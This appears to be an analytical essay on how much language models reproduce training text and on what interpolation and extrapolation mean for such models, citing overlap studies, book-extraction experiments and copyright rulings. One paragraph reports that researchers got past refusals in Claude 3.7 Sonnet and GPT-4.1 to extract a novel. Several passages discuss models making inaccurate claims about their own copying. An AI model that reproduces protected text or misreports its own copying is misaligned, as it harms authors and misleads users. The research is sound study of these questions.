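When researchers search a collection of web text in place of private training data, they miss copies whose sources aren't in the collection. A model might copy from a licensed archive or a web page newer than the collection. Aerni and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on the amount of training text in the output.

Stock phrases, however, raise the overlap rate. One of the models in Aerni and colleagues' study wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which counts as copied because it is exactly 50 characters long, though many people could have written it independently. Another wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of web pages and is more likely to have been memorised. Both strings count equally towards the rate. The rate may therefore be a lower bound on how much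 of the text also appears in the training data, but not on how much was memorised. Aerni and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between common language and a problematic copy, and recommend also looking at the longest matches.

The longest matches also matter because an average can hide them. Suppose one model copies 5 percent of every text it writes, while another copies all of one text in 20 and nothing in the others. Both have an average overlap rate of 5 percent, but the second could cause an editor far more trouble. Long matches are rare in practice. Roughly one text in 10,000 in the study contained a match of 1,000 characters, so a tester who checks only a few hundred texts will probably find none.

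Small edits are the most serious problem for exact matching. If a model changes one letter in the middle of a 62-character match, two pieces of about 30 characters remain, and neither is long enough to count. Renaming variables in code breaks up matches in the same way. *OLMoTrace* relies on exact matches, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming broke longer snippets into short fragments shared by many documents, so the true source no longer came first in the results. OLMoTrace did better than the rival method on seven-token snippets, because snippets that short seldom contain a renamed variable.

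The probability of the exact text also leaves out copies with small edits. For the *Gatsby* passage, Cooper and colleagues found two slightly altered versions with probabilities of .1477 and .0671. The model's chance of producing either the exact text or a close variant is therefore at least .3579, two and a half times its chance of producing the exact text alone. In some other cases, the exact text had a probability of zero, but the altered versions together had more than .85. Testers can't check every version, since a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two changed tokens. The researchers instead follow the 20 most likely continuations at each step. This takes little computation but may miss some variants, so the result is again a lower bound.

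Lemley and Cooper argue on both technical and legal grounds that an altered passage can still be a copy. Their technical argument is that a model can concentrate its probability on a group of versions that differ only in, say, punctuation. Training has then left a strong trace of the passage in the weights, whichever version the software picks, so they count all of these versions as memorised. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, produced a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter book, but with American spelling where the researchers' reference file had British spelling. It would be odd to say the model had not memorised a sentence just because it wrote "color" instead of "colour".

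The legal argument is that copyright infringement doesn't require an identical copy. American courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, and an appeals court held in 1947 that infringement includes imitations altered to disguise the copying. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the nearly exact copies researchers have obtained from models are similar enough to infringe. This conclusion doesn't favour the AI companies that Lemley formerly represented in several copyright cases.

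The technical argument seems convincing for changes of spelling and punctuation, and the *Gatsby* figures support it. It gets weaker as the changes grow, because no natural point separates a variant from a new text. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits in a passage in some of their tests, but that limit is a choice, like the minimum of 50 characters. None of these comparisons between output and source would detect copying when a model retells a paragraph entirely in other words, even if it took every idea from a single page.

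## How much models copy when they are asked to be original

People who ask an assistant for a story or a tutorial usually expect new text, even if they don't say so. In the study that introduced the overlap rate, Aerni and colleagues measured how much existing text models produce in response to such requests. They gave 3,696 ordinary prompts covering 15 tasks to models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. The tasks were creative (such as satire and fictional letters), expository (such as tutorials and encyclopedia articles) or argumentative (such as essays and film reviews). A typical prompt asked for a travel blog post about Rwanda, and none of the prompts tried to make a model recite anything.

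The average overlap rate ranged from about 7 percent for Gemini to about 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus. In an answer of 3,000 characters, 15 percent is 450 characters, or as many as nine separate matches of 50 characters.

The amount of overlap with text on the web depended more on the task than on the model. Every model's expository writing overlapped at least three times as much as its creative writing, and for some models the ratio was close to ten. Encyclopedia articles had an average overlap rate of more than 27 percent, while half of the short stories contained no match. This is roughly as expected, since there are fewer sensible ways to explain how a black hole forms than to begin a story. Overlap also varied among creative tasks, and half of the fictional travel posts had a rate above 5 percent.

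Prompts that researchers write may not resemble what people really ask, so Aerni and colleagues also checked 72,839 answers from two public collections of real conversations. The overlap rates were similar, although these answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero barely changed the overlap. Padmakumar and colleagues found that higher temperatures increased originality, but they looked at much shorter sequences, which are easier to break up.

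### Memory or coincidence

A fluent writer might reach an overlap rate of 15 percent just by using common phrases. To separate memory from coincidence, Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training data ended. The training data could include reports of the earlier events but not of the later ones. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events.

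So about half the overlap in the articles about known events would probably have occurred even if the model had never read about those events. Some of that half may still be memorised, because a model can reuse sentences from old reports of other floods or elections. The comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind, and the events differed, so "almost twice" is a rough figure.

The median overlap rate for human-written stories, explanations and film reviews was zero, while the models' medians ran as high as 7.5 percent. Among the models, only the GPT models had a median of zero, and only for stories. Because the plagiarised film reviews raised the human average, Aerni and colleagues think the gap between models and honest human writers is larger than the one they measured.

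### The longest matches

A 50-character match is often a cliché, so longer matches matter more to someone who wants to publish the text. Almost every text by a model contained a 30-character match. About 2.5 percent contained a 100-character match, and about 0.01 percent contained a 1,000-character match.

Aerni and colleagues looked at the longest match between each model's output and text already online. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code when asked for a tutorial on setting up a web server. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Six of the nine longest matches contained code, even though no prompt specifically asked for a program. Some of this code is boilerplate that many programmers write the same way, but other passages included variable names and comments that two people would be unlikely to choose independently.

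In a few answers, nearly all of the text already existed online, typically because the model had joined long pieces from several sources. An editor who searched for one matching page might miss how much of such an answer was copied, because no single source would contain all of it.

Quotations complicate the count of copied text, because a news article may properly repeat what a politician told a reporter if it names the speaker. The models attributed some quotations correctly, gave the wrong source for others, and left some with no source. Readers can't tell that an unattributed sentence is a quotation, and a model's claim that "I wrote this myself" is then false in a way that matters to an editor.

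### When the instructions forbid copying

In a further experiment, Aerni and colleagues added a system prompt instructing the models to avoid existing text, which none of those earlier prompts did. They told the model that its main goal was to produce content "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet", and explained that a search for a few words of the answer should find no match. Because this described how the researchers measured copying, the experiment was about as favourable a test of whether models follow such an instruction as one could design.

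They also tried a second system prompt, adapted from the one Anthropic used for Claude 3 Opus in July 2024. It gives general advice, such as keeping answers to simple questions short, and does not ask for originality. This prompt is a useful control because some of the first prompt's effect may come from having any system prompt, rather than from the ban on copying.

To save money, the researchers left out the four largest tasks and used the other eleven, with 20 prompts each. The ban reduced the average overlap rate of the Llama 3.1 models from around 16 percent to around 6 percent. For the GPT and Claude models, the rate fell by at least 3 percentage points. The general assistant prompt also lowered the rate slightly but consistently, so the ban accounts for only part of the reduction.

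The prompts had less effect on long matches. With the assistant prompt, matches of more than about 100 characters were as common as with no system prompt. The ban made them rarer and shortened the longest one, but with either prompt the models still occasionally produced strings of 600 to 700 characters that existed online. Those strings are about a paragraph long, which is far too long to be a coincidence in most kinds of prose.

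These models reproduced less text when told to be original, so with that instruction "I do not copy" was true of them in the modest sense that they tried not to. It was still false as a claim that nothing they wrote was copied. A model can cut its average amount of copying by more than half and still give a user a paragraph from somebody's website. The user cannot tell from the lower average whether a particular answer contains copied text.

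The experiment does not show whether a model with such an instruction copies as little as a person, because the four tasks it omitted include all three for which the researchers had human texts. It also does not show how the instruction lowered the overlap rate. The models may have avoided memorised passages, or they may have chosen rarer words throughout. Developers can also train a model to copy less. *ParaPO* (2025) presents one such method and describes prompts and output filters as temporary safeguards that leave the causes of copying in place.

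### What is known about newer models

All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading assistants of 2026. The closest recent measurement improves on it in one respect, by comparing each output with the model's entire pretraining data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three models with public training data, the largest being OLMo 3 32B. It distinguishes what a model can be made to reproduce from what it tends to reproduce otherwise.

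To measure the tendency to copy, the researchers gave the models short sentences that do not occur in the training data and let them continue. Some were everyday sentences that volunteers had written for a language-learning collection, and others came from sources resembling the training data, such as recent Wikipedia articles. To measure the ability to copy, they prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of training documents. In both tests, they counted the outputs that shared at least 50 tokens in a row with any training document, since a match that long rarely happens by chance.

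Models prompted with everyday sentences produced such a match in 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs, depending on the model and its data. The rate was 1.4 to 2.8 percent for sentences from similar sources and 9.0 to 13.6 percent for the openings of training documents. The risk is higher for a user who asks for several versions. When the researchers took ten outputs for each sentence from a similar source, 10.7 to 16.2 percent of the sentences led to a long match at least once.

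With no prompt at all, OLMo 3 produced a long match in 41.4 percent of its outputs. Most of these were coding exercises and other code that appears many times in the training data, which makes the figure less alarming. Barmina and colleagues conclude that a low rate of copying for one kind of input does not guarantee a low rate for another. A model that reports that it rarely copies would therefore have to add what it had been asked to write.

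These were base models, which have not been post-trained, so asking them about their own copying would make little sense. Barmina and colleagues warn that post-training could raise or lower the rate of copying. Their prompts also leave out a common case, in which a user names a book or an author without quoting.

Two smaller checks from 2026 found very little copying. *Mimir* (2026), which describes a model with fewer than two billion weights, used the same approach with 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish and found only two matches of 50 tokens or more. Small models generally memorise less than large ones, so this is weak evidence about the leading assistants. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested recent commercial models, including GPT-6-sol, by giving them the titles and abstracts of real research papers and having them write papers to match.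 The GPT models' papers did not reproduce the originals, some of which the models had probably seen in training. The long passages they shared with the originals included a full literature reference and the titles from the prompts. But each generated paper was compared only with the original behind its prompt, so the check would have missed text copied from any other paper.

### Whole books

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to get four commercial models to recite books. In their best run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model reproduced 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim. The figure for the same book was 76.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent with Grok 3 and 4.0 percent with GPT-4.1.

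These results are unusually high. The researchers chose mainly books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, and they tried eleven that were still in copyright. In most experiments, recall was 10 percent or less. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so the four numbers can't be used to rank the models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused to continue the book, and the researchers had to get past safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned out to be able to produce nearly all of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of what a model has memorised, and so is the sentence "I can't recite that book", because "can't" may mean "am not allowed to".

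This is consistent with the low rates of copying in ordinary writing. A model asked for a new story about a school for wizards will very probably not reproduce a chapter of *Harry Potter*.

### "Rare" according to the developers

Developers have long said that models rarely reproduce their training data, and in 2026 OpenAI gave figures for this in court. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction, or 0.00012 percent. According to the memorandum, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims*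 (2026) covers the parallel case brought by book authors and quotes OpenAI as putting the rate there at no more than 0.00007 percent, typically with a few dozen words copied.

In the study by Aerni and colleagues, the share of texts with a 100-character match is about 20,000 times as high as OpenAI's figure of 0.00012 percent. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

| Measurement | What the percentage counts | Result |
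|---|---|---|
| Aerni and colleagues | Texts that share at least 100 characters with any page in a web collection | About 2.5% |
| Barmina and colleagues | Outputs that share at least 50 tokens with any training document, after an ordinary sentence | 0.4 to 2.8% |
| OpenAI, news case | Conversations that reproduce one of the publishers' articles | 0.00012% |
| *Mimir* | Training documents that share at least 50 tokens with an output, after an ordinary prompt | At most 0.000056% |

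The 0.000056 percent in the last row is one match among about 1.8 million training documents. As a share of the 1,000 prompts, one match would be 0.1 percent, nearly 1,800 times as much. The share of answers is the relevant number for a user who wonders whether an answer contains copied text.

OpenAI's rate leaves out any text that ChatGPT copied from other sources. It also depends on how often people ask about the publishers' articles. OpenAI points out that two-thirds of the Times articles date from before 1981, and few people need ChatGPT's help with news that old. The rate is good evidence that the publishers' articles seldom appear in ChatGPT's answers, which is what the court has to consider, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical answer is copied.

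A filter may also have kept the number down. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from before the company began blocking the reproduction of protected books and articles. Such a filter acts on the model's output, so the model itself may copy more than users see. But the filter is probably not the whole explanation. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* mentions 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations. That total equals the 20 million and 88 million logs combined, which suggests that the number of cases is tiny even with the older logs included.

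OpenAI also argues that large amounts of copied text appear only after unusual prompting. Its expert asked about 710 of the publishers' articles and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. When he tried to extract 19 articles with over 9,400 prompts, using techniques that OpenAI says "no ordinary user would conceive of", he obtained an average of 2.3 percent of their text. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and got parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles.

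This account comes from a party arguing its own side, but it fits the independent research fairly well for long passages from a particular work. Ahmed and colleagues also extracted the least text from GPT-4.1. The account does not hold for copying in general, because Aerni and colleagues used no unusual prompts and still found matches of more than 1,000 characters. It also does not hold for every developer, since two of the four models in the book experiments reproduced *Harry Potter* on request. OpenAI's own evidence includes 24 cases in 20 million conversations, which is few but enough to make the claim "ChatGPT never reproduces news articles" false.

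Anthropic makes a different argument in a case about song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' summary of the filing, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company argues that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics that Claude produces. But if Claude had just reproduced some lyrics, the statement "I do not reproduce lyrics" would be false no matter who was responsible for the copy.

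### What courts have found

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court rejected a similar argument in a case about nine songs that the collecting society GEMA had brought against OpenAI. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and ChatGPT had returned the lyrics exactly or with slight changes. The court held that the models had memorised the songs and that the operator was liable for the output. It said that a user who provoked a copy might be responsible instead, but that a simple request did not count as provocation.

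The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics without knowing exactly what was in the training data. It compared the lyrics with the output and, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, decided that the matches were too long and complex to be coincidence. Cooper and colleagues would also require a comparison with similar texts from outside the training data. The court's inference still seems sound for whole choruses, because the prompt contained little more than a song title, so the models could not have copied the lyrics from it. The inference would be much weaker for a single line about love and rain, which could more easily match by coincidence.

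The ruling concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o and is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the same Munich court later found memorisation in Suno, which generates music, and compared the model to a compressed music or image file. A British judge had not accepted that an image generator contained copies, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The judges disagree mainly about whether weights that can produce a work count as a copy of it, which someone checking a model's output does not need to settle.

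American courts have so far said little about how much models copy. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in the first two decided cases, against Anthropic and Meta, found that training can be fair use, a legal exception to copyright. Both judges also said that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence of copied output, so the rulings do not show that the models never copied.

In October 2025 a judge in New York allowed authors to proceed with claims that ChatGPT's output infringes their copyrights. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), he considered two answers about George R. R. Martin's books similar enough to the novels for the claims to continue. He did not rule that the answers infringed copyright.

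The lyrics case against Anthropic shows how hard it is to discuss copying without clear categories. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that the judge thought new lyrics mixed from old ones might be permissible. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. They expect American courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. If they are right, we will learn more from future rulings about how easily people can obtain particular works than about how much models copy unasked.

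### Claims and outputs, measured separately

Aerni and colleagues never asked the models whether they had copied anything. Researchers do not appear to have published any study in which they ask a model this question and then measure how much the same text overlaps with existing text. The evidence on what models claim and what they copy comes from different experiments, mostly with different models. Together, these experiments can show that a sweeping claim is false, but not whether a model is more likely to admit copying when it has copied more.

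This gap matters because a model's reports could be highly accurate even if they did not depend on what it had copied. Suppose every answer from a model ends with a statement that the answer contains no passage of 100 or more characters from the web. At the rate in the 2024 study, this would be correct for about 97.5 percent of the texts. With a limit of 1,000 characters it would be correct for 99.99 percent, and with a limit of 30 it would almost always be wrong. Only the choice of limit would change the accuracy, since the same statement would be attached to every text whatever it contained.

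A proper test would have to compare the model's reports about texts with long matches to its reports about texts without them. Aerni and colleagues have already published much of the material needed: the texts their models wrote and the matches they found. Anyone could give Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, the prompts and its own texts again and ask which passages it had copied. The main difficulty would be finding enough texts with long matches, since one would expect only about 250 in 10,000 to have a match of 100 characters.

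## What interpolation and extrapolation mean for a learned system

Some models produce statements such as "I avoid extrapolating" or "I only interpolate between things I have seen", which imply that their output stays close to their training data. Interpolation and extrapolation are terms from mathematics. Someone who has measured the temperature at noon and at 2 p.m. interpolates to estimate it at 1 p.m. and extrapolates to estimate it at 5 p.m.

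*How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) traces extrapolation to around 1940, when the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener each worked out how to predict the next values of a series. Wiener applied the method to missile trajectories and then to messages. In this sense, a language model extrapolates whenever it writes, because every new token continues the text past its current end, so a model's claim that it avoids extrapolation must refer to a different sense of the word.

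### From a line to a convex hull

Suppose the data are the numbers 2, 5 and 9. They span the range from 2 to 9, so handling a 6 is interpolation and handling an 11 is extrapolation. If each data point has two coordinates, we can picture the points as pins in a board with a rubber band stretched around them. The region inside the band corresponds to the range from 2 to 9. For more coordinates, Cao suggests picturing a dome that encloses the data. In any number of dimensions, this region is called the convex hull.

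A point lies in the convex hull of a dataset if it is a weighted average of the data points, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. With the data points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) is inside, because it is half of the first plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) is outside, even though each of its coordinates is within the range of the data. The coordinates of each data point add up to at most 4, so those of any weighted average do too, but 3 and 3 add up to 6.

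*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies this definition to machine learning. A model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull of its training data or on the boundary, and extrapolates otherwise. The number of dimensions is the number of values that describe each data point, so even a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

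### Three meanings of interpolation

Researchers also use the word "interpolation" in two other senses. In one, the data lie on a curved surface, or manifold, and a model interpolates when a new point lies between neighbouring data points along that surface. The Earth's surface is a manifold. A straight line from Lisbon to Tokyo runs underground, but a traveller who stays on the surface passes through places between the two cities.

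Many researchers believe that natural data have this form, an idea called the manifold hypothesis. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs of faces make up a tiny part of all possible pictures. A few numbers, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light, might describe much of the variation among photographs of faces.

In the remaining sense, interpolation describes the model rather than a new point. A model interpolates if it fits its training data exactly, like a curve that passes through every dot on a graph. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this "interpolation regime" with their own definition. Theorists used to expect such a model to do badly on new data because it would have learned the noise along with the pattern. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes how experiments contradicted this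 expectation. As models get larger, their error on new data often falls, then rises around the size at which they first fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

A language model cannot fit its training data exactly, because it would have to give every next token a probability of 1, and documents that begin with the same words continue in different ways. A model that came close could reproduce almost all of its training data. In this sense, "I interpolate" would be close to a report of memorisation, although most users would probably find it reassuring.

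Some writers use "extrapolation" even more loosely, for any strong ability to handle new cases. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) mentions this usage and reports finding no existing definition of the term in the machine learning literature. It bases its definition on the convex hull because this extends the familiar one-dimensional meaning to many dimensions.

### Why new points usually fall outside the hull

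In two dimensions, the hull of a few hundred random data points covers most of the area they came from. In high dimensions it doesn't, because almost all of the volume is near the edge. The part of a disc within 90 percent of its radius contains 81 percent of its area. In a 100-dimensional ball, that part contains 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.003 percent. A new random point will almost certainly be close to the edge, where the hull of the other points rarely extends.

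Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem on how much data is needed for a new point to fall inside the hull. Suppose N data points are drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball, and then one more is drawn the same way. According to the theorem as they state it, the chance that the new point falls inside the hull of the first N approaches 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if N is smaller. The threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions, 1,092 for 30 and 10¹³ for 100. These figures indicate only a rough scale, because the theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit.

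The required number of points seems to be far higher. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reports a theorem by Pivovarov that the hull fills almost none of the same ball until N reaches roughly d^(d/2). The share of the ball that the hull fills is also the chance that a new random point lands inside the hull, so the two theorems contradict each other. The lower threshold is probably the number of points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others. That happens much sooner, since one point unusually close to the centre is enough.

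Frieze and colleagues also give a threshold for points from a cube, about 2.14^d. The table applies all three formulas, which are all asymptotic.

| Dimensions | Ball, as Balestriero and colleagues state it | Ball, Pivovarov's theorem | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 10¹³ | 4 million |
| 30 | 1,092 | 1.4 × 10²² | 8 billion |
| 100 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10³³ |

If we counted each of Llama 3.1's 15 trillion (1.5 × 10¹³) training tokens as a data point, the lowest of the three thresholds would allow interpolation in 100 dimensions, but no collection of text could be large enough to meet the other two. Correcting the theorem therefore strengthens the conclusion Balestriero and colleagues draw from it.

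Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs, because these are not distributed like random points in a ball. They used about a million training photographs and 100,000 test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. A network already trained on ImageNet turned each photograph into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents its content. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and checked how many test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. The share was 90 percent with 10 numbers, 26 percent with 20 and 1 percent with 30.

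Using all 512 numbers could not have raised the share of test photographs inside the hull. A weighted average that matches a photograph on all 512 numbers also matches it on any 30 of them, so a photograph that is outside the hull with 30 numbers stays outside when more are added. Training the network did not raise the share either. When the researchers replaced the network with a random mixture of the pixels, 22 percent of the test photographs were inside the hull at 30 numbers.

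A point outside the hull can still be close to it. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in two smaller collections was outside the hull of the training images. In one of them, CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while the two training images farthest from each other were 13,621 units apart. Yousefzadeh therefore separates two levels of extrapolation. An input may be moderately outside the hull but within the scope of the model's training, or it may be outside that scope altogether, as liver scans would be for a shoe classifier asked about tumours. Image classifiers routinely succeed at the first level.

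This success makes the hull a poor predictor of failure. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) nevertheless predicts that language models will "fail catastrophically" on tasks that need combinations of parameters outside the hull of their training examples, and it applies the same test to text embeddings. If the test were valid for embeddings, we would expect image classifiers to fail on nearly all new photographs too. The test is more plausible when a few quantities describe a task, such as the voltage and temperature of a circuit, because a hull with so few dimensions can contain many new cases.

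### Between neighbours on a curve

Defenders of interpolation can accept this geometry and reply that the hull is the wrong region to consider. Suppose the training data are two points on a circle of radius 1, at 0 and 90 degrees. Their hull is the chord, the straight line that joins them. A new point on the circle at 45 degrees is at distance 1 from the centre, but the chord in that direction is only about 0.71 from the centre. The new point is therefore outside the hull, and a model that handles it extrapolates. Along the circle, however, the new point is halfway between the two training points, so if we describe each point by its angle alone, the same model interpolates.

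The new point would still be outside the hull if there were more data. With a data point at every whole degree, a new point halfway between two neighbouring ones is outside by 0.00004 of the radius. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses the circle to show that a new random point is outside the hull with probability 1, however many points there already are. The centre of the circle is inside the hull but a full radius away from every data point. Similarly, an even blend of a cat photograph and a truck photograph is inside the hull of any collection that contains both, but it looks like a double exposure.

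Balestriero and colleagues had considered curved data. When they sampled points from a curve that bends through many dimensions, new points on the curve still fell outside the hull. They concluded that whether new points fall inside depends on the smallest flat space that contains the data, even if a few numbers are enough to describe a position on the curve. They are right about hulls, but this doesn't show that the hull is the right test, since the point at 45 degrees is not unusual and yet falls outside for the same reason.

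*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) tested the reply on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The last layer before the answer represented each image as 128 numbers. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then tried to rebuild the original 128. The classifier, given the rebuilt numbers, kept its accuracy when the autoencoder had used eight compressed numbers, and in some cases four. In spaces that small, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images, compared with about half in the 16-number space.

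The even split at 16 made it possible to test whether being inside the hull helps. Being inside made no reliable difference to the classifier's accuracy. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor. Whether an image was inside or outside the hull, the classifier was likely to label it correctly if it was close to the training data and more likely to get it wrong if it was far away.

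One objection is that compressing data into fewer dimensions can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the 256 corners of a cube in eight dimensions, each of which is outside the hull of the other 255. Eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions all placed some corners among the others, as if they were inside. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy partly answers this objection by showing that the compression preserves the information the classifier needs. Still, another autoencoder might arrange the same images differently and change which of them are inside. The finding about distance is more secure because it also held for the original 128 numbers.

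Yousefzadeh rejected the manifold reply because test images stayed outside the hull even in a layer with 64 numbers. But images on a curved surface in 64 dimensions would also fall outside the hull, as the points on the circle do in two dimensions.

Freeborn thinks "both accounts are probably right", because most neural network predictions are extrapolation relative to the hull but close to interpolation on the manifold. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence. The two sides disagree much more about which region matters than about where the points are. Freeborn adds that networks are probably poor at extrapolating beyond the manifold, which fits Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that accuracy drops with distance. But the experiments used images and fairly simple classifiers, and Freeborn leaves language models as a whole for separate treatment.

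### What counts as close for a text

Whether a text counts as interpolation or extrapolation can depend on how it is turned into numbers. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes an example by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. A network learns to return whatever binary number it receives, but its training data contain only even numbers. It is then tested on odd ones. On the number line, 5 lies between 4 and 6, so this looks like interpolation. In binary, 4 is 100, 5 is 101 and 6 is 110. If each digit is treated as a separate coordinate, the last one is 0 for every even number and for any digit-by-digit average of even numbers, so 5 lies outside the hull. According to Freeborn, Marcus's network handled nearby even numbers well but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. The binary version explains this failure better because it is what the network received.

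How distance is measured also matters. The numbers 63 and 64 are neighbours, but in binary they are 0111111 and 1000000, which differ in every digit. In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), researchers trained a small language model to add and multiply in binary, but kept a block of neighbouring problems out of the training data. When they chose the block by similarity of the written tokens, the model did almost as well as before. When they chose it by numerical value, the model's accuracy was 4 to 6 percentage points lower.

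The most literal representation of ordinary text has one coordinate for every combination of a position and a token. The coordinate for "first token is *the*" is 1 if the text begins with "the" and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the training data are "the cat sat" and "a dog ran". Their average is half "the" and half "a" in the first position, so it isn't a real text. However large the training set is, the only real texts inside the hull are the training texts themselves, and a text that differs from all of them by even one token is outside.

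We could instead count words and ignore their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would then be the same point, so a model trained on the first could write the second without extrapolating, even though they describe very different events. A third option is to use a model's own activations, which place texts with similar content near each other. But these activations depend on the values learned in training. *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal*, a forum post about whether language models can create new knowledge, points out that different learned values could move a text from outside the hull to inside it, even if the text and the training data stayed the same.

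If a model's claim "I minimise extrapolation" means that it seldom extrapolates, the claim is almost always false in the hull sense. Useful representations of text tend to have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nearly every prompt is outside the hull, and the model answers it anyway. This is an inference from the mathematics and from experiments with images, but a fairly safe one, because 30 dimensions were enough to put 99 percent of the ImageNet photographs outside the hull.

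The claim may well be true in the manifold sense. A request to explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old has many close neighbours in the training data, such as explanations for nine-year-olds and explanations of how plants take in water, while a request for the plot of a novel published last week may have none. A model could keep extrapolation low by answering the first kind of request and declining the second, and testers can check for this behaviour by giving it unfamiliar tasks.

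The claim is neither true nor false, though, until someone chooses a representation and a distance measure, much as "it is 20 degrees outside" is neither true nor false until the scale is known. A model that makes the claim rarely specifies the representation or the measure. Without a list of its training texts, it also cannot have measured the distance to them.

### Copying as the absence of extrapolation

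Models sometimes generate answers saying that they neither copy nor extrapolate. These two claims are in tension because no output extrapolates less than a recited training text. Such a text is one of the data points, so it lies in their convex hull under any representation, and its distance from the training data is zero. To avoid copying, a model has to produce text that is further from its sources.

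*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit with a definition. The definition covers all models of a given kind that have learned the training data perfectly, and it measures the worst they could do on a text at a given distance from that data. Such models tend to agree on texts close to the data but can behave very differently on texts farther away, where the training data doesn't determine which model is right. This uncertainty disappears at distance zero, which the paper calls interpolation. An exact copy of a training text is at distance zero.

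In the literal representation, which has a coordinate for every position and token, the only texts inside the hull are copies. Any text that is not a copy is therefore an extrapolation, so the sentence "I neither copy nor extrapolate" contradicts itself.

The two claims conflict only if both are about the output. A model can answer a new prompt with text copied from its training data. For example, a user might write three paragraphs about a difficult week and then ask for a Keats ode to cheer them up. That conversation is surely not in the training data, so the model has to deal with an unfamiliar input, but the ode it recites is still a copy.

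Cao makes the same connection, writing that "extrapolation also helps a chatbot avoid plagiarism". A model that goes beyond its training data can produce text without revealing where it came from. Cao also attributes invented references to this ability. When a chatbot makes up a citation, it combines a likely title, a likely author and a journal that might have published such an article. The result is new text, but the user wanted a copy of an existing reference. A model that never reproduced anything from its training data could not correctly cite a paper or quote a line of poetry.

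Cao's point about plagiarism needs a qualification, since a model can also plagiarise by rewording a source. Cao's account supports the claim that a model's output can hide its source, but not the claim that the output doesn't depend on one.

The claims "I do not copy" and "I do not extrapolate" can both be true if the first is about wording, as it normally is, and the second is about content. The claims in the table are assessed on that basis.

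| Output | Wording | Content | "I do not copy" | "I do not extrapolate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Keats ode, recited | Old | Familiar | False | True |
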